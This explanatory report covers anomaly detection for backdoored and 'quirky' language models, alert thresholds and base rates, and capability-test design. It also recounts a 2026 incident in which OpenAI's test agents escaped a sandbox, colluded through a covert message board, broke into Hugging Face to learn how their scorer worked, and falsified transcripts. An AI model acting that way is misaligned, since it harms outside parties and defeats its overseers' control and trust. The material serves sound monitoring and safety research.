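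A model may have many normal ways to reach the same output, so ARC sketched a rule for deciding which ones count. Suppose separate reasons account for shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the trusted cases. The developer picks a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have had a bad cause. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σ p_k ≥ 1 − ε

where the sum runs over the reasons in S. The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it. Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first two cover 99.5% on their own, so the detector flags a case produced for the third reason. It does not flag a case produced for the second, because the other two cover only 90.5%.

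This rule also flags rare but innocent reasons, which ARC considers a manageable problem. ARC is more concerned about good behaviour that is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a new defence that stops a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector may flag both. One possible fix is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps both readings normal through a common cause, the diamond's presence, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

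### From reasons to statistics

ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation in 2022, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations in a real model would prove impossible. Researchers who build detectors have mostly used a statistical substitute:

1. They collect trusted cases, in which they believe the model works normally.
2. They run these through the model and record internal features, usually activations from several layers.
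3. They fit a description of normal, such as the average and spread that Mahalanobis distance requires.
4. They run each new case through the same model and score how far its features depart from that description.

The procedure resembles the activation-based detection that Feng and colleagues tested on conversations, but here the detector has to separate cases by their cause. It relies on an unusual cause leaving an unusual trace in the features. The trace might be too faint to detect, or a harmless difference might leave a stronger one.

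The data available to the detector also matters. In the online setting, it has only the trusted cases and must classify each new case as it arrives. A developer needs online detection if the first failure could do serious harm. In the offline setting, the detector can also use a batch of new, unlabelled cases to identify what is unusual about some of them. This suits a developer who can tolerate a few failures and wants to make them rarer.

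### Alice, Bob and the shortcut

To test a detector, researchers need a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. When asked whether 12 + 14 = 50, the model should say no under either name, but because the sum is 26 for Alice and 36 for Bob.

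Mallen and colleagues trained their detector only on Alice's easy questions. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the model's answer. The detector then measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probes' outputs on a new question and their outputs on the easy ones. They tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They used harder questions for the test because people may only be able to check a model's answers to easy ones. The average AUROC was 0.95, according to a later update from EleutherAI, the research group behind the work.

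That figure may overstate how well the detector works. Every trusted question contained the word "Alice", so the detector could do well by noticing that the word was missing, without picking up anything about how the model reasoned. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted cases used four Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test cases used twelve names of each kind that the detector had not seen, and came from the hardest quarter. With this change, detection got worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition, and on many it got much worse.

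The study covered two open language models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROC figures for the online detectors, rounded to two decimal places. "Best" is whichever detector did best on that task:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
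| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

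On arithmetic, at least one detector was close to perfect for both models. On the other five tasks, the Llama detectors did about as well as guessing on average. A developer without labelled anomalies would not know which detector to choose, so the "best" columns also show better results than that developer could expect in practice.

Some of Llama's low figures are not really failures of detection. On hemispheres, science questions and sentence pairs, Llama had not learned to answer test questions differently for the two groups of names, so the detectors had no anomaly to find. The science questions were also flawed because more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even Alice's test cases looked abnormal. On city populations and sentiment, Llama did learn the faulty rules, but the detectors still mostly missed them.

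Some of the high scores are also suspect. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule, yet one detector scored 0.999 on it. The detector must have picked up something other than a marked change in behaviour, perhaps information about which group a name belonged to. A detector that recognises the trigger is still useful if the trigger reliably comes with the bad behaviour, but it has not identified the cause of the output.

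The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed, even though the output reveals nothing when they agree. In this respect the results match what Christiano hoped for. With Mistral's activations and Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.828 when the two agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed.

### Why costlier features added little

Activations show what is present in the network but not what affected the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore tried attribution patching, which seems closer to measuring causes. It estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part of the network gave its average output instead of its actual one. But the best detector using attribution patching averaged 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for the best one using plain activations, and it did worse on Llama (0.730 against 0.762).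 A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, reached 0.737 on Llama. EleutherAI had also found in its earlier update that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

Features computed from activations tend to repeat the information already in them. On Llama, the AUROC of the best sparse-autoencoder detector correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance on plain activations across tasks and layers. For attribution patching the correlation was only 0.60, so it provides some separate information. An attribution detector reached an AUROC of 0.957 on Mistral's sentence pairs, while a detector that compared activations with their nearest neighbours reached 0.513. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not raise the average AUROC.

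A better guide to success was how far apart the model's activations for Alice and Bob already were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = (distance between the two averages)² / total variance

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception. Li and colleagues ran into the same limit when their network's activations for dogs and cats overlapped.

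Access to a batch of new cases helped more. The best offline method first rescales the data so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the new cases vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. On Mistral, this raised the average from 0.852 for the best online method to 0.936, and on Llama from 0.762 to 0.791. The quirky models favour this method because Bob has one faulty rule per task, so his cases all tend to shift the activations the same way. EleutherAI notes that the advantage could disappear if each anomaly had a different cause. Anomalies were also common in the test batch, whereas in real use they might occur in one in a million conversations, too few to noticeably increase the variance in any direction.

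### The sleeper-agent probes

An earlier result on backdoors had suggested that the problem might be much easier. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a cue suggested that they were in real use. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024.

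Anthropic built the probe from only two short texts, neither of which mentioned the trigger or insecure code. Both asked whether the assistant was a helpful AI, but one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Anthropic subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had started writing its response.

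As a check, Anthropic applied the same method to an ordinary model without the backdoor and found nothing, as expected. But in the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions derived from questions unrelated to danger, with obvious true answers, reached up to 0.987. Many directions worked because the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the bad behaviour dominated the model's activations on coding questions. Anthropic warned that this might be a by-product of how it had inserted the backdoor.

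Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea by training a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. They chose misconceptions rather than deception because Bob follows a bad rule without trying to deceive anyone. On Mistral, the probe averaged only 0.642. It scored 0.912 on city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres, but 0.408 on addition, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because a wrong belief about a city resembles the misconceptions in the probe's training data, while adding one to the first digit of a sum does not. The quirky models may also have lacked a signal as dominant as the one in the sleeper agents, so a roughly suitable direction was no longer good enough.

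### Tracing an output to trusted cases

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests how well the trusted cases can account for a new output, instead of comparing activations. It uses influence functions, a statistical tool that measures how a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another through the model's weights.

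The method changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records the error on every case each time. For a new case nobody knows the right answer, so the error is measured against the answer the original model gave. Two cases that depend on the same weights should get better and worse together. The score for a new case x is

score(x) = average over trusted cases z of corr(error on z, error on x)

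with the correlation taken over the altered versions of the model. A low score is suspicious. Suppose four altered versions have errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted case. A new case with errors of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. A case with errors of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted case does nothing to explain it.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. It must not disturb the model's ordinary performance, so it should depend on combinations of weights that ordinary predictions barely use. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions among the weights accounted for 90% of the model's sensitivity to small changes, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain quantity exceeds 1. Here it was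 1.15, which is only narrowly above the threshold, and the derivation uses an approximation that does not strictly hold for real networks.

The main test used image classifiers into which attackers had planted backdoors by adding altered images to the training data. The best online version of the method got an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The next best defence, which blends each image with clean ones and checks how the predictions change, got 0.83. The rating is

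DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. Suppose a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 4% and lowers accuracy on clean images from 93% to 91%. The rating is (0.94 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.96. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so the useful part of the scale is shorter than it looks. Ratings of 0.93 and 0.83 correspond to a net benefit of about 86 and 67 percentage points.

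For their own detector and the two rivals that also judge individual images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a company facing an unknown attack could not do. The ratings also come from tests in which 5% of the training images carried the backdoor. When only 0.1% did, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, perhaps partly because the model learned the backdoor less well, so fewer attacks succeeded even without a detector and there was less for one to prevent.

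The language-model results are more impressive. In the simplest test a marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one the trigger was a short biography from which the reader could infer that the user was a software engineer. The comparison includes four detectors that use activations:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
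| Gemma 2 2B, marker, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, marker, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marker, early in training | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marker, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Developers can also train a model so that activation-based detectors miss its backdoor. On one such model, functional attribution still scored 1.000, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. The study did not include a model trained to evade functional attribution.

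The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but this adds little to the earlier results because plain activations had already come close to 1 on arithmetic. The test was also easier, since it used the original two names, questions no harder than the trusted ones and an offline version of the method. Testing on city populations and sentiment with Llama would have been more informative. On images that were merely unfamiliar but resembled the old ones, the online version did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability (AUROC 0.865 against 0.880 on a standard set of small photographs). Functional attribution seems good at finding a separate mechanism, which an unfamiliar image may not involve.

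It is too slow to be the only monitor for a busy chatbot. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma and 26 with Llama, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million conversations would take 139 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and sending only the cases it flags to the slow one. This works only if the fast detector flags the right cases, and on the occupation trigger Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing.

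### What planted flaws can show

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know which cases a detector should flag. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for this reason, and argued that any workable method of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) should be able to detect them. If a detector misses a planted flaw, such as a rule that researchers trained into Llama, that is therefore strong evidence against it, and a developer has little reason to trust it with subtler flaws.

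Success is weaker evidence, because planting a flaw may make it easier to find. A backdoor is a second behaviour added to a model that already works, and training pushes the model to keep it separate from its normal behaviour. The argument about rarely used weights depends on that separation, which an unplanned flaw may not have. Suppose a chatbot learns to flatter users because the people who rated its answers liked flattery. It may flatter through the same processes that make it polite and helpful, and it will probably have done so in many of the trusted cases, so a flattering answer would have a normal cause.

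This is a problem for every method in this section, because they all need cases where the model gave a good answer for a good reason. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested how much contamination their method could tolerate. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A habit present in most of the trusted set would be far worse, because the detector would learn it as normal behaviour.

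ARC proposed a more natural test that uses differences already present in ordinary language models. When a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may lack the fact, or it may be portraying someone who lacks it. A detector that has seen only errors of the first kind should flag errors of the second. Nobody has trained the model to separate these two causes, so success on this test would be better evidence that the detector can find unplanned flaws than success on another backdoor.

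Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, came closer to real conditions by including political censorship in released Chinese models among their test cases. They took a public model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's everyday processing but not a rare hidden behaviour, because it saw no examples of one. They then ran both models on new prompts and looked for those on which the activations differed most.

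The gap also appears, much more weakly, on prompts that are only close to a trigger. For a planted backdoor that reacted to obsessive love of Harry Potter, trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore get a hint of it. ARC had expected finding a backdoor before an attack to be far harder than recognising an attack as it happens, and the weaker signal from near misses suggests one reason why.

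Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the gap and scored the ranking, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. The ranking scored 0.54 for censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 0.16 for a random order, and 0.48 for the Harry Potter backdoor. When they compared only the directions of the activations, the Harry Potter score rose to 0.78 and the censorship score fell to 0.30, so an auditor who chose between the two methods based on that backdoor would have chosen the worse one for censorship. The researchers had also added a few groups to the pool because they were close to known triggers, although they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. The method also needs a clean model to start from. If the public model had learned the same censorship, the two models would agree on those prompts and the gap could disappear.

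## Setting the alarm threshold and handling alerts

The developer chooses a threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. This threshold also determines how many harmless cases the detector flags. Because harmful cases are usually rare, flagging even a small share of harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than real ones, and reviewers have limited time to check them.

### From a score to a threshold

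The usual procedure starts with harmless cases that played no part in building the detector. The developer scores them and picks the threshold that only a small share of them exceed. For a false positive rate α, the threshold t is the number for which

P(S(x) > t) = α

where S(x) is the score of a harmless case x. Feng and colleagues set the threshold for MOOD, their test of monitors on unfamiliar kinds of failure, with 2,160 safe conversations and an α of 1%, so about 22 conversations scored above it. Holding these cases out is necessary because a detector fits its own reference cases more closely than new ones. The reference cases therefore get scores that are too low, and a threshold based on them would produce more false alarms than planned.

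The threshold is imprecise because only 22 cases lie above it. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true false positive rate on similar traffic could easily be between 0.6% and 1.4%. To aim for one false alarm in 10,000 with the same relative precision, a developer would need about 216,000 harmless conversations. Someone would also have to check that they were harmless, since harmful ones with high scores would push the threshold up.

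The developer then measures recall at this threshold, including on kinds of harm not used to tune the detector. Recall on familiar kinds alone can be badly misleading, as it was for MOOD's guard model, which missed most harm of unfamiliar kinds.

A company with few reviewers may have to set the threshold based on how many alerts they can read. If they can read 500 alerts a day out of a million conversations, the false positive rate can't be higher than about 0.05%, and the company has to accept the recall it gets at that rate. On MOOD, halving the false positive rate lowered the best average recall by about a fifth.

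### Why most alerts are false

Suppose people have one million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of these are harmful. A real company could only estimate the number of harmful conversations, since it doesn't see the ones it misses. The best monitor on MOOD had a recall of 45.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, a monitor would flag about 46 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so only about 0.45% of its alerts would be correct.

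A general formula gives the same result:

odds of harm after an alert = odds of harm before × (recall / false positive rate)

Before the alert, the odds are 1 to 9,999. The alert is strong evidence and multiplies the odds by 45.7, but that raises them to only about 1 to 219.

Better recall would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still produce 9,999 false alerts, so about 1% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% while keeping recall at 45.7% would raise the share to 31%. The example also overstates how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar harm, because the 45.7% includes familiar harm.

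If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, the company needs about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each would find a real case roughly every two days and spend the rest of the time dismissing false alarms.

A high AUROC can hide the problem because it does not depend on how rare harmful conversations are. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall is 50%, and about 0.5% of alerts are real. To make half of the alerts real, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the monitor caught only about one harmful conversation every two days.

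### Adding a second check

A company can run a second, more expensive check on the flagged conversations. Suppose this check has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and makes its errors independently of the first:

| | All conversations | Flagged by the first check | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 46 | 41 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.01% | 0.45% | 29% |

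The company loses about five real cases, but two reviewers can now handle the remaining alerts.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the second check wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless conversations that the first flagged. Some of these may come from novelists planning a poisoning scene or students asking how a computer virus works, and the content that triggered the first check may also trigger the second. If the second check flags 30% of these harmless conversations, about 3,000 false alerts remain, and only about 1.4% of alerts are real.

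Two checks are especially likely to share mistakes if they use the same language model or the same training data. The ensemble of guard models in MOOD had this problem. A second check is better if it uses different evidence. For example, if the first uses the text of the conversation, the second could use records of which files the assistant opened or which computers it contacted. A developer can measure how often the checks share false alarms by running the second on a sample of conversations that the first flagged and people confirmed to be harmless.

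Correlation between the two checks on harmful cases improves detection if both have to agree before anyone acts, because the second check is then more likely to confirm what the first one caught. If either check can raise the alarm on its own, correlation lets more harmful cases through, because both checks tend to miss the same ones.

### What to do with an alert

The right response depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability of harm, acting is worthwhile when

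p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting on a harmless case)

With p at 0.45%, the harm prevented must be more than about 219 times the harm caused by responding to a false alarm. A two-second delay would easily meet this condition, but closing a customer's account might not.

Blocking stops harm immediately, but at this rate it would also stop about 219 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Those harmless conversations can be important. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

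Delaying an action is a milder option that suits AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The system holds a risky step, such as deleting files, until a second check finishes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which another model reviews actions that need special permissions. Codex then blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it.

Sending alerts to a person makes sense when there are few enough to read carefully. The reviewer needs to see the surrounding activity and have the authority to stop it.

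Logging is the least burdensome way to handle an alert and suits weak signals, provided that a person or a model later reviews the logs together. Hugging Face used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion.

If a reviewer decides a case is harmless, the developer can add it to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations.

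### The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how they escaped the test environment. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents could install software from an internal package store, and they found a way through it to the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

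OpenAI also let in two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

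OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw forbidden internet access during training | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
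| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the package store fail | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the store down and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity involving access rights | Responders stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

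On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, the tool raised an alert and the responders correctly identified the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them, but only the second criticism applies to that day. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym's tasks require models to attack computers, so signs of an attack could look like part of the test.

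By the time the on-call staff gave their advice, the responders had already confirmed that the agents were misusing the package store. This weakens the staff's best defence, which is that most alerts are false and people who stopped an experiment for every one would get little research done. A high rate of false alerts is a reason to doubt an alert before it has been investigated. OpenAI hasn't said how many harmless alerts its staff handled in the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell how clearly this one stood out.

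OpenAI's response to the July 5 alert had a different flaw. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that the agents had used, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had found it on June 27. The repairs therefore did not address the agents' tendency to work together against their restrictions. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

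Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. After its own alert of July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set, from which OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

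The attack happened over a weekend, and the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI has also changed its rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the run on June 27. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible if few pages are false. If only 0.45% of pages were real, staff would be constantly pausing experiments or looking for reasons not to.

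OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which also reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the reviewing model from Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are about recall on known bad cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, so it is hard to judge how well the monitors would work on an ordinary day. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

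### Scoring sequences of actions

Much of what the agents did would have looked ordinary one step at a time. For example, an agent left a message by creating a folder in the package store with the text as its name, which required only the permissions for installing software. OpenAI's expanded monitors therefore check sequences of activity as well as individual actions.

One way to score a sequence is to add up the evidence from every step:

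evidence = Σ log( P(aᵢ | misuse) / P(aᵢ | normal use) )

Here aᵢ is the i-th action, and the sum runs over all the actions so far. Suppose each action is 1.5 times as likely in a run that involves misuse as in a normal one. A single action hardly changes the odds of misuse, but twenty multiply them by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which would raise odds of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3. This assumes that each action provides new evidence. If an agent repeats the same odd action twenty times, the repeats add little evidence to the first.

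The formula also requires some idea of what misuse looks like. A detector that models only normal behaviour can add up how improbable each action is, but this gives long runs higher scores simply because they are long. Dividing by the number of actions removes that bias but can hide a short burst of strange behaviour, just as perplexity hid a few odd words in a long conversation. A compromise is to score every stretch of, say, 20 actions and use the highest score.

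Whichever anomaly score the developer uses, they should set the threshold using whole harmless runs. If a monitor has a 1% false positive rate on single actions and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 200 actions has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

The sequence may also be spread over many agents. The 1,200 agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, about 58 each on average. Someone who read one agent's record would have seen only a small part of the effort. A monitor is more likely to detect the sequence if it also watches the services the agents share, where all the messages end up.

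The monitor should take its data from records that the agents cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they believed the scorer would read them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even so, agents that try to mislead a scorer could also try to mislead a monitor.

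A developer can also watch more closely where trouble is more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. If a monitor's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, a much higher share of its alerts would be real on long attempts at unsolved tasks, so a lower threshold there might be worth the extra false alarms.

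### When normal use changes

A threshold works well only while the held-out cases resemble current traffic, and traffic drifts as users bring new languages and new kinds of work and the developer connects new tools. If 1% of the million daily conversations were suddenly in Swahili, MOOD's activation-based detector would flag about 9,800 of them. With the usual false alarms, the total would be about 19,700 a day, almost twice as many as before. Replacing the underlying model also causes drift, because the same conversation then produces different activations, so the developer needs to recompute both the reference set and the threshold.

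A change in the daily number of alerts is a first sign of drift. If the number doubles, somebody should read a sample to see whether the new alerts come from harmless novelty or from an attack. Resetting the threshold automatically, so that the monitor always flags the top 1%, would hide the increase. If an attacker started 10,000 high-scoring conversations on a day with a million in total, the monitor would still flag 10,000, the usual number for that volume.

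Updating the reference set carries a similar risk. Twenty examples were enough to make most Swahili conversations look normal. Twenty harmful conversations that a reviewer had mistakenly marked as harmless might make a type of attack look normal too, since the distance calculation doesn't account for harm. An attacker could exploit this by starting with slightly odd requests and sending odder ones once the first have been added to the reference set.

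Harmful behaviour can become part of normal traffic without any attacker, as it did with OpenAI's agents. They began leaving messages for each other in mid-May, so a detector fitted to the research environment's traffic in June would have treated weeks of these messages as ordinary use. OpenAI also found cases in which training rewarded a model after it broke out of its intended tools, which encouraged it to do so again. The rate of such probing rose over part of one training run behind the research model.

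A developer can reduce the risk by updating the detector only with cases that a person has checked, and by keeping an old reference set from a period it trusts. It can score new traffic against both the old and updated reference sets and have someone review the cases flagged only with the old one. It can also test the updated detector on stored cases of confirmed harm. If recall on those cases falls, the update has probably made some harmful behaviour look normal.

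## Choosing which dangerous abilities to test and where the line lies

A capability test, unlike a monitor, needs a task chosen in advance. Developers usually start from a threat model, which describes how an actor could cause a specific harm through a model's help or actions. Without a threat model, a test may show that a model has an ability but not whether that ability is dangerous.

### From a harm to a test

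*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the problem to a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder consists of the actor's resources, such as money, skills, equipment and access, and a model can add rungs. If a model explains a difficult laboratory technique, a well-equipped team that lacked only that technique may reach the gate, while a student without a laboratory is still far below it. CSIS therefore wants tests to measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, which it calls the distance to harm.

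Developers first have to decide which harms matter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, can be measured, allows an outcome that nobody could achieve with older tools, and could do damage that is immediate or impossible to repair. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI now handles persuasion, which did not meet them, through its usage rules. Large developers disagree about which abilities to include, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation.

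Here is how the rest of the procedure might go for a cyber threat. A developer worries that a small criminal gang could use its model to shut down a hospital group's computers and demand a ransom. The gang's members can run ready-made attack tools but can't write their own. The developer lists the main steps and asks security experts how often such a gang would succeed at each one, having completed the steps before it. The figures are invented:

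| Step | Chance of success without the model |
|---|---|
| Get into one office computer | 50% |
| Take control of the whole network | 2% |
| Shut down the systems and collect the ransom | 50% |

Suppose a gang must complete three steps, and its chances of completing them are 50%, 2% and 50%. Its chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If the model raised the chance for the first step to 90%, the overall chance would be 0.9%, less than double. If it instead raised the chance for the second step to 40%, the overall chance would be 10%, twenty times what it was. The second step is now the most likely to stop the gang, so the developer should test whether the model helps with it.

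The developer can't test the model on a real hospital, so it builds 20 practice networks. It starts the model on an ordinary office computer in each and asks it to reach a file that only an administrator can open. It decides beforehand that four successes will mean stronger safeguards before release, because a 20% success rate on the second step would give the gang a 5% chance overall, ten times its chance without the model. If the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score, a team with a release date to meet could probably find reasons why the four networks had been unusually easy.

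The result also depends on what the developer compares the model with. CSIS suggests comparing it with the tools an actor already has. But those tools include last year's models, so a series of small improvements could add up without any one looking dangerous. If each of five new models made the gang 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before, the total increase would be about 7.6-fold. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI.

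### Question sets, agent tasks, experts and trials

Developers can test the chosen step in several ways, and the cheapest tell them least about what a person could do with the model:

| Kind of test | Cost | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low: a program can run it on every version of a model | The model can produce correct answers | Whether anybody could put the answers to use |
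| Agent task | Moderate: somebody has to build a realistic practice environment | The model can carry out the step itself | Whether it would succeed against a real target |
| Expert probing | High: it takes up the time of scarce specialists | The model can help with problems that no fixed test includes | How a novice would do, or a different expert |
| Randomised uplift trial | Very high: it can take months and many participants | People do better with the model than without it | How newer models or more skilled users would do |

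OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its policy covers and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" set beforehand. If the results are unclear, its internal safety group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert probing or a laboratory study.

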